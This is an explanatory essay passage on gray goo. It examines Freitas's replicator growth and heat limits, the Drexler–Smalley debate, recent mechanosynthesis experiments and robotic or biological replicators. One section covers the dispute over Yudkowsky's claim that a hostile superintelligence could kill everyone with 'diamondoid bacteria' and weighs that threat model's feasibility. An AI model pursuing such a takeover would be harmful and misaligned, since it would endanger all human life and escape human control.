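Freitas also worked through a hotter case, with a temperature ceiling of 300 K (27°C). That allows the replicators to give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat. At a million watts per kilogram, they reach this limit when they weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kg in total, or 0.001 percent of the world's biomass. Starting from one machine, they reach that mass in less than two hours. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

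Nothing in physics would make a replicator stop at 27°C. It would have to sense the temperature and limit its own replication, which a mindless machine might not do. Freitas suggested the boiling point of water as a more natural limit, because many of the chemical reactions a replicator needs would fail above it. At that temperature, the last doubling would take about two weeks, and the heat would already have killed all life.

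A fast-growing patch might also overheat locally, whatever the global average temperature. Burning the biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. This would warm the oceans and the top kilometer of land by a hundredth of a degree if it spread evenly through them, but would heat the biomass and the replicators by about 5,000°C if it stayed trapped there. The heat has to escape from where the replicators are consuming biomass, and air conducts heat poorly. This is probably a better reason to doubt a two-hour conversion than the global heat balance, though Freitas left others to work out the details of how air would carry the heat away.

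### How much warning the heat would give

Freitas argued that people who kept watch would have ample warning, because fast replicators would give off a lot of heat and slow ones would leave time to respond. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, the software engineer Hal Finney (2000) found the 20-month case absurd because it requires replicators to hide while they eat the biosphere. He argued that people would notice the loss of New York regardless of temperature readings. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Robert Bradbury (2000), who had reviewed Freitas's paper before publication, agreed about the 20 months and said the paper's purpose was to set limits.

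Finney's objection can support either side, because obvious destruction is also a warning. The value of that warning depends on how much time passes between the first clear signal and the point at which the damage can no longer be controlled. Freitas did not calculate this time for heat, but his figures are enough to do so. If the signal is one watt of added heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, it would be about 25 times the heat from all human energy use, which *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts at about 0.04 watts per square meter. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, and each kilogram of replicators gives off a million watts, so the signal corresponds to about 5 × 10⁸ kg of replicators. The 300 K ceiling is at 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, a hundred times more. Growing a hundredfold takes 4.6 replication times, or roughly eight minutes.

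So the seven months comes after the warning period, which could last only minutes. By the time the ceiling took effect, the replicators would be giving off about a hundred watts per square meter, enough to warm the planet by 19°C in Freitas's model, but nearly all the biomass would still be uneaten. Anyone who already had a way to destroy replicators could still save a great deal, but someone who started designing a defence at that point would probably be too late.

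The eight-minute interval would be longer for slower replicators, because it is always 4.6 replication times. It would be 77 minutes if they copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, and four or five days if each copy took a day.

Air temperature would lag far behind the replicators' heat output in any case. If all the replicators' heat at the 300 K ceiling went into the air, it would warm the atmosphere by only about 1°C a day, so the 4°C of warming that Freitas treated as an alarm would arrive several days late. The same delay weakens Finney's estimate that replicators need only six or seven doublings, "a matter of minutes", to go from 4°C of warming to boiling the planet. With less rounding, his method gives just over five doublings, but these only bring the replicators to a heat output that would eventually boil the surface. Even at that output, the air would take around two weeks to reach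 boiling point.

Watching for hot spots looks more promising than watching the average temperature. Bradbury argued that the sensors of 2000 could already detect very small hot spots. If a single replicator escaped and copied itself every 100 seconds, its descendants would together weigh a kilogram after 68 minutes and give off a megawatt of heat from one small area. Today's geostationary weather satellites take an infrared picture of a whole side of the Earth about every ten minutes, but the colony would grow 400-fold between pictures.

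Finney replied that replicators scattered widely over the globe might produce no detectable hot spots, which would leave too little time between the first noticeable warming and the destruction of the biosphere. His point about hot spots is sound, so heat can give useful warning of an accident at one site but little warning of a widespread release. A deliberate attacker could shorten the warning further, and Freitas concluded that defenders would have to find hostile replicators while they were still multiplying.

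Finney also complained that the paper treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. McCluskey (2000) made the same complaint in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, pointing to AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as dangers that people often detect early and still fail to stop.

### Energy per kilogram

The waste-heat limit depends on the assumption that replicators release 100 MJ per kilogram. If they released a tenth as much heat, they could grow ten times faster under the same heat ceiling, and Finney pointed out that the seven months would then shrink to about three weeks. He thought 100 MJ was much too high. Freitas's own estimate for green plants was 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler believed that 0.1 MJ was possible in theory. Freitas calculated that at 0.1 MJ, the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling water.

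Bradbury replied that early machines would be less efficient than plants, which have had billions of years to improve, and that very efficient machines would have to work slowly. He knew of no evidence that anything could be both efficient and fast.

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) gives the heat that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases when it grows at full speed in a rich broth, producing a new cell every 20 minutes. England's figures for the cell's mass and number of chemical bonds put this at about 5 MJ per kilogram of dry matter, a twentieth of Freitas's 100 MJ. The comparison favors the bacterium, which grew in ready-made amino acids and sugar and did not have to break down wood or make diamond. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that fast copying must release 100 MJ per kilogram.

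England derived a minimum amount of heat that a replicator must give off, depending on how fast it copies itself and how durable the copies are. *E. coli* gives off less than three times this minimum. Even if it were correct, this law would do little to support Freitas's argument, because the minimum rises only with the logarithm of the copying rate. A bacterium that divided ten times faster would have a minimum only about 6 percent higher.

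*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that no such universal minimum exists. England's formula compares the rate at which each replicator copies itself with the rate at which each one turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Kolchinsky shows that the laws of thermodynamics do not allow both rates to stay fixed as the population grows. A real replicator may instead break down into other waste products, but then copying and decay are separate processes, and the rate of one does not constrain the heat released by the other. Physics therefore does not guarantee in general that fast replicators release a lot of heat. The amount depends on the particular chemistry, which is unknown for machines that do not exist.

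### Rechecking the seven months

Freitas also probably overestimated the heat. Making each kilogram of replicator releases 100 MJ, and his growth formula ends with 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators, so making them all releases about 1.2 × 10²³ joules. But in his heat formula, he counts 100 MJ for every kilogram of *biomass*, including the water, and assigns all of that heat to the last doubling, which would make only half of the replicators. His seven-month estimate is therefore based on about 10²⁴ joules, more than eight times the heat released by making the replicators. Taking the biomass apart would release some extra heat, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

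Newer estimates of the biosphere shorten the time again. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies and estimates that all living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure, with an uncertainty of 1.7-fold either way. About 15 percent of that carbon is deep underground, mostly in slow-living microbes that a replicator on the surface would not easily reach.

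Balbi and Lingam, however, use a better heat balance that includes both reflected sunlight and the greenhouse effect. In their model, the same warming takes about a third less heat, so replicators would have to work more slowly to keep to a given temperature. Freitas had expected a correction of about this size.

The table applies these changes one after another to his hotter case, with 19°C of warming. Only the first row is his.

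| Assumptions | Time spent at the heat ceiling |
|---|---|
| Freitas's figures | About 7 months |
| Counting heat only for finished replicators | About 26 days |
| Also using the carbon total from Bar-On and colleagues | About 12 days |
| Also including the greenhouse effect and reflected sunlight | About 18 days |
| Also releasing 10 MJ per kilogram instead of 100 | About 2 days |

These times are rough, but they make distance a greater obstacle than heat for an accidental release from a single site. The replicators would need about a month to spread on the wind, which is longer than any of the corrected heat limits.

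McCluskey pointed out that even a correct heat limit might not protect anyone. It limits how fast replicators can turn all the biomass into copies of themselves, but a forest would die long before they had converted all of it. He imagined replicators that used a tenth of what they ate to make copies and stored the rest. Destruction could then spread about ten times faster than the heat limit for full conversion allows. He said a proper limit would start from the least energy needed to kill living things, which Freitas had not calculated.

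### The sea floor, the air and bare rock

Replicators might also multiply somewhere other than in living matter and attack the biosphere later. Freitas considered three such places.

The largest supply of carbon is in the sea. Methane deposits under the seabed and carbon dioxide dissolved in the water each contain at least ten times as much carbon as all life on Earth. Freitas called replicators that grew there "gray plankton" and thought their heat would make them detectable. He calculated that 0.005 watts per square meter would warm the water near the bottom by a noticeable 1°C over a depth of 100 meters. By this estimate, instruments could detect 20 million kg of replicators, which would have used less than a billionth of the carbon.

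This calculation can't be right, because it assumes that heat moves through seawater only by conduction, as if the water stood still. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas gives the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior as 0.05 watts per square meter, ten times his detection threshold. By the same reasoning, the bottom of the ocean should already be 10°C warmer than the water 100 meters above it, but it isn't, because currents carry the heat away. Gray plankton would have to be far more numerous before anyone could detect their heat. Freitas also suggests sampling the sea floor, which does not depend on heat.

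The airborne case is the most alarming. Here the replicators float, take their carbon from carbon dioxide, and run on sunlight. Freitas called them "gray dust", a name he took from Ralph Merkle. They would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, since air contains hardly anything else. Their replication time is the energy needed for one copy divided by the solar power that one machine collects:

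τ = 4ρEr / (3fηI).

In this formula, ρ is the machine's density, E is the energy per kilogram, r is the radius, f is the share of the surface that collects light, η is the efficiency and I is the strength of the sunlight. Smaller machines copy themselves faster, for the reason Moore gave in 1956. A machine with a radius of one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) would take roughly 3 to 15 hours to copy itself, and one with a radius of a tenth of a micron would take 18 to 90 minutes. Freitas also calculated how fast the machines could collect carbon dioxide and got similar times. However, his printed formula gives about 12 seconds where his table lists 12,300 seconds, so the sunlight limit is the one to rely on.

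Ultraviolet light would destroy machines that were too small, so Freitas settled on a radius of 275 nanometers and a replication time of 2,750 seconds. Dust grown from one machine would block 1 percent of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, leaving about 3.5 hours between the first measurable dimming and darkness. The machines would then shade one another, so growth would stop being exponential, and they would take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, the dust would weigh 0.085 milligrams per cubic meter, not much more than the ordinary dust in the air of an industrial city.

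The two-day estimate leaves out travel time. By Freitas's own formula, dust from a single site would need about a month to cross the world on the wind, and people would see the sky darken over one region first. Because randomly scattered specks overlap, they would block only about 63 percent of the sunlight when their combined area equals the Earth's. Even with both corrections, losing most of the sunlight would be a catastrophe for nearly everything that grows.

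Finney called this "an amazingly virulent threat" but doubted that anyone could build a replicator from only those four elements, because most of the larger designs needed others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whom Bradbury quotes, objected to Freitas's assumption that a single chemical bond broken by ultraviolet light would disable a machine. The assumption is cautious for showing that a machine would work, but it could underestimate how fast the machine would spread, because a tougher replicator could be smaller and would copy itself sooner.

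Replicators made from rock ("gray lichens") would grow much more slowly. They would have plenty of silicon, aluminum and iron but would depend on sunlight for power. Even if they covered all the land on Earth and captured 30 percent of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. By then they would have converted the top centimeter of the continents. There would be less time than that to respond, though, because a film far thinner than a centimeter would kill plants.

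Heat would also be a weaker signal for replicators in the air or on rock. As Balbi and Lingam explain for solar panels, machines that run on sunlight mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected into space. Monitors would have to look for dimming or for the machines themselves.

### What the calculations take as given

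All these figures describe how fast a working replicator could spread. As a commentary published by Edge noted at the time, they help in interpreting signs of spreading nanorobots but do not show whether such machines are feasible. The 100 seconds and the 100 MJ both come from Drexler's designs on paper, and nobody has measured either in a working machine. Freitas wrote that a replicator able to eat the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to build, and that its design would demand "exquisite attention to numerous complex specifications".

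## Whether molecular replicators can be built and whether anyone needs them

In 2000 nobody had built anything like the fast mechanical arms of Freitas's replicator, and scientists disagreed about whether such arms could work. A free-living replicator would also need a lot of equipment that a machine in a factory doesn't. By 2004 Drexler himself was arguing that nobody had a good reason to build such a replicator.

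### How an assembler would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or a gas and react when they collide in the right way. A molecular assembler would instead hold molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. Its arm ends in a tool, a molecule carrying a small reactive fragment such as a pair of carbon atoms. The arm presses the fragment against the workpiece until a new bond forms, then pulls back. This strains the fragment's bonds to both the tool and the workpiece, and normally the weaker one breaks. If the bond to the tool breaks, the fragment stays on the workpiece, and the arm picks up a new fragment for the next step.

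Every step needs the right fragment in a known orientation, with nothing nearby that could react with it. A factory can buy pure chemicals, but a free-living replicator would have to make its own from whatever it landed on. Wood, for example, is a tangle of cellulose and lignin mixed with water and salts. The machine would have to cut this apart, pick out the useful pieces and convert them into fragments that fit its tools. Leaves or beetles would require different chemistry. Oxygen and water can ruin an exposed tool, so the machine would also need a sealed interior with a gate that admits only chosen molecules. Freitas's design allows about 70 million atoms for all of this, as well as for a power supply, a means of travel and the instructions for making a copy.

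Umbrello and Baum (2018) point out in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, are the usual proof that molecular machines can manufacture things. But ribosomes work in water and have soft, flexible parts, and the early dispute was about whether a dry machine with rigid parts could do the same.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought molecular replicators could not be built. He made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. According to its subtitle, nanometer-scale robots will "never" arrive.

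Smalley argued that an atom taking part in a reaction also interacts with the atoms around it, so an assembler would need a manipulator for each of these atoms to control the reaction completely. Because the manipulators are themselves made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometer across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a manipulator would often not come off in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental.

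Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced it in a chemistry magazine, along with three other letters. Drexler said that no proposed assembler had such fingers. The arm would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms are already bonded together, so it would not need to grip each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise reactions without fingers.

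Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where a nanobot would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He wrote that enzymes work only in water and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. A water-based replicator would therefore share many of the limitations of living things, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries." He overstated the point about water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, but it was fair to ask what the dry chemistry would be.

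Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry the molecules and positioning devices would press them together. Keeping the wrong molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected millions of steps a second, as reliable as computer switching. If a reaction gave the wrong product, designers could change the molecules, the position or the target.

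Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list."

The letters left that question open. Drexler cited his own calculations but had no experimental evidence. Smalley gave reasons to expect difficulty but did not prove that only an enzyme could overcome it. Industry was already growing silicon crystals and diamond films without enzymes or water. Neither man discussed how a machine might use a forest as raw material. Drexler's factories would run on prepared chemicals, so even if he was right about everything in the exchange, gray goo would require further inventions.

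### Heat, water and surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones took Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) more seriously than Smalley did. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he found no obvious errors in the book and no clear violation of physical law. But he complained that many vital components were still "black boxes" and that nobody had a convincing route from existing technology to the finished machines.

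Jones described the physical difficulties in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). Water is so viscous at the nanoscale that a microscopic submarine could not coast. Water molecules would constantly jostle it and bend its parts. Surfaces this small also attract each other strongly, so the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Living cells use the jostling and stickiness to move and assemble molecules. Jones thought engineers should copy cells in this respect, and that rigid machinery was the approach least likely to succeed.

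How much the jostling matters depends on stiffness. If a part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, heat typically displaces it by

x = √(k_B T / k),

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter moves by about 0.02 nanometers, an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. If it is ten times softer, it moves by about 0.06 nanometers, which could easily put a fragment in the wrong place. Heat is therefore a reason to build with something like diamond, as Drexler proposed. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's objections, adds that microscopes already position atoms at room temperature despite thermal noise.

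Another objection in that discussion is that the surface of a very small diamond tends to rearrange itself into graphite. The reply cites adamantane as a counterexample. It is a cage of ten carbon atoms, arranged as in diamond and capped with hydrogen, and it survives melting at 270°C. This shows that some tiny pieces of diamond are stable, but not that gears and bearings made from them would be. The problem of sticking surfaces has no such simple answer, and it would be worse for a machine in wet soil than for one sealed in a vacuum.

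Jones concluded that people should stop worrying about gray goo, because its designers would have to make something better adapted to the Earth than life is. He thought this would remain unrealistic for at least twenty years, and those years have passed without anyone doing it. But his standard may be too strict. A replicator could be worse than bacteria at almost everything and still do great harm if nothing could eat it or compete with it.

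### What laboratories can do

Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. A year or so later, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, commented on Jones's blog that nobody had demonstrated any of the mechanosynthetic steps in *Nanosystems*. Laboratories have now demonstrated several basic steps, but they are still far from what Kurzweil forecast.

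The most relevant results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors. A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample, and researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their probe is a flat-ended silicon chip, which is also the workpiece. Each of the tall molecules on the sample below is both a tip for viewing the chip and a tool for changing it. The body of the tool is an adamantane cage with one carbon atom replaced by germanium.

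To place carbon, the operators strip a protective iodine atom from a tool, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They line the tool up with the target and switch off the voltage, so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction. They bring the two together, pull them apart and take a picture. If nothing has changed, they try again 50 picometers closer, less than half the length of the carbon pair. Afterwards, they check the result with an unused tool.

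In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) did this on bare silicon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go.

| Step | Experiment | Successes |
|---|---|---|
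| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 163 of 163 (100%) |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 (97%) |
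| Extend one pair to a chain of four | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair as well | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 (84%) |

The result on bare silicon is close to what Smalley predicted. Pressing the molecules together always had an effect, but almost half the time it was not the one an operator trying to add carbon would want. In many cases the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The calculated strengths of the two competing carbon bonds differ by less than 1 percent, so small details can decide the outcome.

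The other rows support Drexler's reply that designers can change the conditions. The hydrogen coating left the carbon pair with essentially one place to go, and the success rate rose from 54 to 93 percent. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium in the tool with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K (about −196°C). So reliable mechanosynthesis is possible without enzymes or water. Smalley's list of workable reactions is still short but growing.

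These structures are tiny. The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, arranged in an X, and the longest carbon chain has four. Blue and colleagues also carved an L-shaped hole by removing about ten silicon atoms one after another.

The error rate is a bigger problem than it first appears because errors accumulate over many transfers. Cowie and colleagues succeeded in 327 of 351 attempts, or 93 percent. At that rate, a sequence of nine transfers would finish without a mistake about half the time, and a sequence of 100 about once in 1,200 tries. Freitas's replicator would need about 35 million transfers if each delivered two atoms. To have an even chance of building it without a fault, the failure rate would have to fall from 7 in 100 to about 1 in 50 million. A design that tolerated or corrected faults could work with a higher failure rate. Blue and colleagues took a small step toward correcting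 faults by using another tool to remove a misplaced silicon atom.

Cowie and colleagues do not report how long a transfer takes, but it is certainly slow, because they record a new image after every approach. If we guess ten minutes per transfer, placing 70 million atoms in pairs would take about 670 years, whereas Freitas assumed 100 seconds. Automation should speed this up. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes an automated system for moving atoms or molecules into patterns, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory can now manipulate single molecules.

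The equipment is also very far from copying itself. The carbon experiments ran in a vacuum at 4 K, about −269°C. Chemists made the tools beforehand, and each tool delivers only one carbon pair. None of the resulting structures is a working part of a microscope.

DNA offers a quicker way to make larger objects. In DNA origami, a strand about 7,000 units long folds into a designed shape when short matching strands stick to it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that a single small batch yields about a trillion copies, and that a typical flat piece has around 200 points where designers can attach other molecules. Each piece contains hundreds of thousands of atoms. But chemists have to supply the strands, so DNA origami has almost no closure.

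### Factories instead of replicators

If assemblers do become practical, their makers may have little use for free-living ones. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They proposed factories in which rows of molecular machines, fixed in place, pass parts to larger machines. A desktop-sized factory could build useful products, including another factory, so production capacity could still double repeatedly, which had been the main attraction of replicators. But the factory could not move about or draw materials or energy from its surroundings, and it would stop if someone cut off its power or chemicals.

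A fixed machine is also better at making products. A free-living replicator has to devote part of its tiny body to finding and digesting food, protecting itself and storing a full set of instructions, none of which helps it make anything for its owner. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarized the paper's message as saying that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. So the abilities that gray goo needs would make a company's product worse. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator.

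This was a change of emphasis for Drexler, whose 1986 book had made replicators famous. When the paper appeared, he still said that runaway replicators were possible in theory, but that nobody could build them with the tools of the day. He complained that the fear of them had crowded out more serious questions, including competition between countries. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), he still distinguished the abilities he had described in *Engines of Creation* from those in *Nanosystems*. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that he considers his analysis of the small, mobile assemblers in *Engines of Creation* more uncertain than his analysis in *Nanosystems*.

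Drexler wanted governments to fund molecular manufacturing, so he had a motive to play down gray goo. Smalley had a similar motive, since he worried that frightening stories would reduce public support for nanotechnology. But the engineering argument for factories does not depend on Drexler's motives, and the people doing the work seem to agree with it. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, aimed in the long term to build a factory that works with diamond-like materials, and the detailed development plan published in 2025 also leads to a factory.

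The claim that nobody would want a free-living replicator has one weakness. Moore and Dyson both wanted one, because a machine that lives on sunlight, air and rock needs no deliveries. Umbrello and Baum suggest that atomically precise manufacturing could make cheap devices for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Factories could make these devices by the million, but someone might let them copy themselves to save money. Unlike a laboratory accident, that would be a deliberate choice with a visible risk, though it might end just as badly.

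The greater efficiency of factories would not deter someone who wants to destroy the biosphere. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that advanced nanotechnology could be used to build a runaway replicator, but thought this would be very difficult and that there would be little incentive to do it. They also thought other weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to armies. That is probably right for governments, which have little use for a weapon that would also destroy their own country. It is less reassuring about a small group that wants to kill everyone. Such a group would first need assemblers far better than anything in Ottawa, and would then have to make replicators that work outdoors, which involves problems that commercial work on factories would mostly leave unsolved.

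The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were more dismissive in a July 2004 report requested by the British government. They found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. Drexler has said that critics such as Smalley, Jones and the Royal Society misunderstood his ideas. The academies described the research of 2004 fairly, but their findings were weak evidence about what is physically possible, because hardly anyone had tried to build such machines. A company is now pursuing mechanosynthesis with Canadian government money, but its goal is manufacturing, and it has shown no interest in machines that operate outdoors.

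### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky revived the question of deliberate design when he suggested that a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria." These would be microscopic machines made of diamond-like material, much like the gray dust Freitas had described.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, investigated the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) and consulted Moriarty. The earliest use of "diamondoid bacteria" that titotal could find was a Twitter post from September 2021. The blogger suspected that Yudkowsky had invented the phrase, and objected that readers would take it for an established scientific term. Defenders correctly replied that only the name was new, since Yudkowsky had described a superintelligence using molecular nanotechnology at least ten years earlier and had cited Freitas's work. But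 the idea's age has no bearing on whether the machines would work.

titotal's more important argument was about the slow progress of the experiments. Diamond is much harder to work with than silicon. Heating a silicon sample to about 1,200°C and letting it cool reliably produces large, flat, clean areas, while a good diamond surface takes far more preparation. If the microscope's tip loses its shape, the operator has to repair it on a metal sample and then return to the diamond. One critic answered that such details hardly bear on the disagreement, which was about what an intellect far beyond ours could do. titotal thought they were relevant to whether even such an intellect could invent the technology quickly.

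The details matter because a superintelligence would face the same surfaces and chemistry. But they are better evidence about how hard the first steps are than about how long a much more capable designer would need, especially since so few people have worked on the problem. The choice of materials raises a separate difficulty. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another online essay from 2023, observes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid that shortage by using only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but they would then have no metal catalysts. Living cells use manganese to split water and iron to capture nitrogen from the air, and nobody has shown how a diamond-like machine would do either without metals.

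The Ottawa experiments have made part of titotal's account out of date by showing that a machine can place carbon where its operators want it. But the experiments were done on silicon, which avoids the difficulties of preparing diamond, and have so far produced a chain of four carbon atoms, not diamond.

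## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Large machines avoid most of the chemistry that makes molecular replicators difficult. Industry already produces motors, steel frames and microchips, so a robot assembled from them could in principle assemble another. Making the parts is much harder than assembling them. Every artificial replicator so far has relied on people for the difficult parts, and the designs that would not need people have not been built.

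### Printers, blocks and frog cells

RepRap is a 3D printer that prints the plastic parts for another RepRap. Adrian Bowyer, a British engineer, began the project in 2005, and three years later a printer with parts from an earlier RepRap was making a part for its own successor. Volunteers have continued to build RepRaps, but they buy the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and plastic, and they assemble each machine by hand. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a study of how a similar machine might work on the Moon, argues that true self-replication needs nearly 100 percent closure in matter, energy and information. A RepRap that printed its own motors and circuits would come much closer, though someone would still have to assemble it.

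Modular robots have the opposite limitation. They can assemble a copy of themselves but cannot make the parts. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a tower of four motorized cubes that bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People placed the new cubes at fixed pick-up points, and each cube already contained its own motor and microchip. Von Neumann had warned that sufficiently complex parts make replication trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, gives the example of a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished twin.

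Lipson's later group at Columbia University went further in assembly but not in making parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a bar-shaped robot called a Truss Link, which is 28 centimeters long, stretches to 43, and has a magnet at each end. Six of these bars can crawl together into a flat shape and fold up into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron can pick up a seventh bar and use it as a walking stick, which makes it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. It can also drop a bar with a dead battery and replace it with a fresh one.

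In the experiment closest to reproduction, a finished robot on a slotted platform reached down and lifted a flat group of six bars until they closed into a new tetrahedron. The final version of the setup worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot crawled away without the seventh bar and did not build another. People controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. When Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with random commands, the bars often formed the flat shape but never a tetrahedron. Each bar costs more than $200 in materials and comes with motors, electronics and charged batteries.

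Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells, and they copied themselves for more generations. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and swam. The researchers put twelve balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Over five days, the larger piles became swimming balls too. The researchers then moved these offspring to a new dish with more loose cells.

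In four of five trials the process lasted one generation, and in the fifth it lasted two. The offspring became smaller each time until they could no longer swim. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, so the swimming was necessary. The team then searched for a better body shape in simulation using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. It found a C-shape that gathers cells more effectively. When the researchers sculpted the first generation into that shape, copying lasted up to four generations.

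The offspring of the C-shaped parents were still balls, however. Because the parents did not pass on the improvement, xenobots are a poor example of machines that evolve as they spread. Xenobots also do not eat, and they fall apart after about two weeks, when the energy stored in the original egg runs out. To replicate, a xenobot only has to push together loose frog stem cells, which already contain all the chemistry of life, but it would find no supply of these cells outdoors.

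### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's study group tried to design a system that would do everything, from digging up soil to assembling finished machines. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" to the Moon, where it would unfold into a factory 120 meters across. Paving robots would melt the soil into a floor with focused sunlight. Mining robots would carry more soil to a chemical plant, which would separate the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tons of its own machinery each working year, enough for one copy of itself.

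That one-year replication time was an assumption. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the study, describe it as a trial value. The team then estimated that achieving it would take 63 to 146 tons of equipment, which is consistent with a 100-ton seed. They called the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle, so the study is not good evidence that a real factory could copy itself in a year.

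The study's most useful calculation concerns raw materials. For each chemical element n, the amount of soil needed per kilogram of machinery is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93 percent. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1 percent of the machines, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. The scarcest element, relative to how much the machines need, determines the total.

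A factory that used the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Either factory could get 90 percent of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, so most of the digging would be for the last few percent. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 percent closure and ship microchips and other vitamin parts from Earth.

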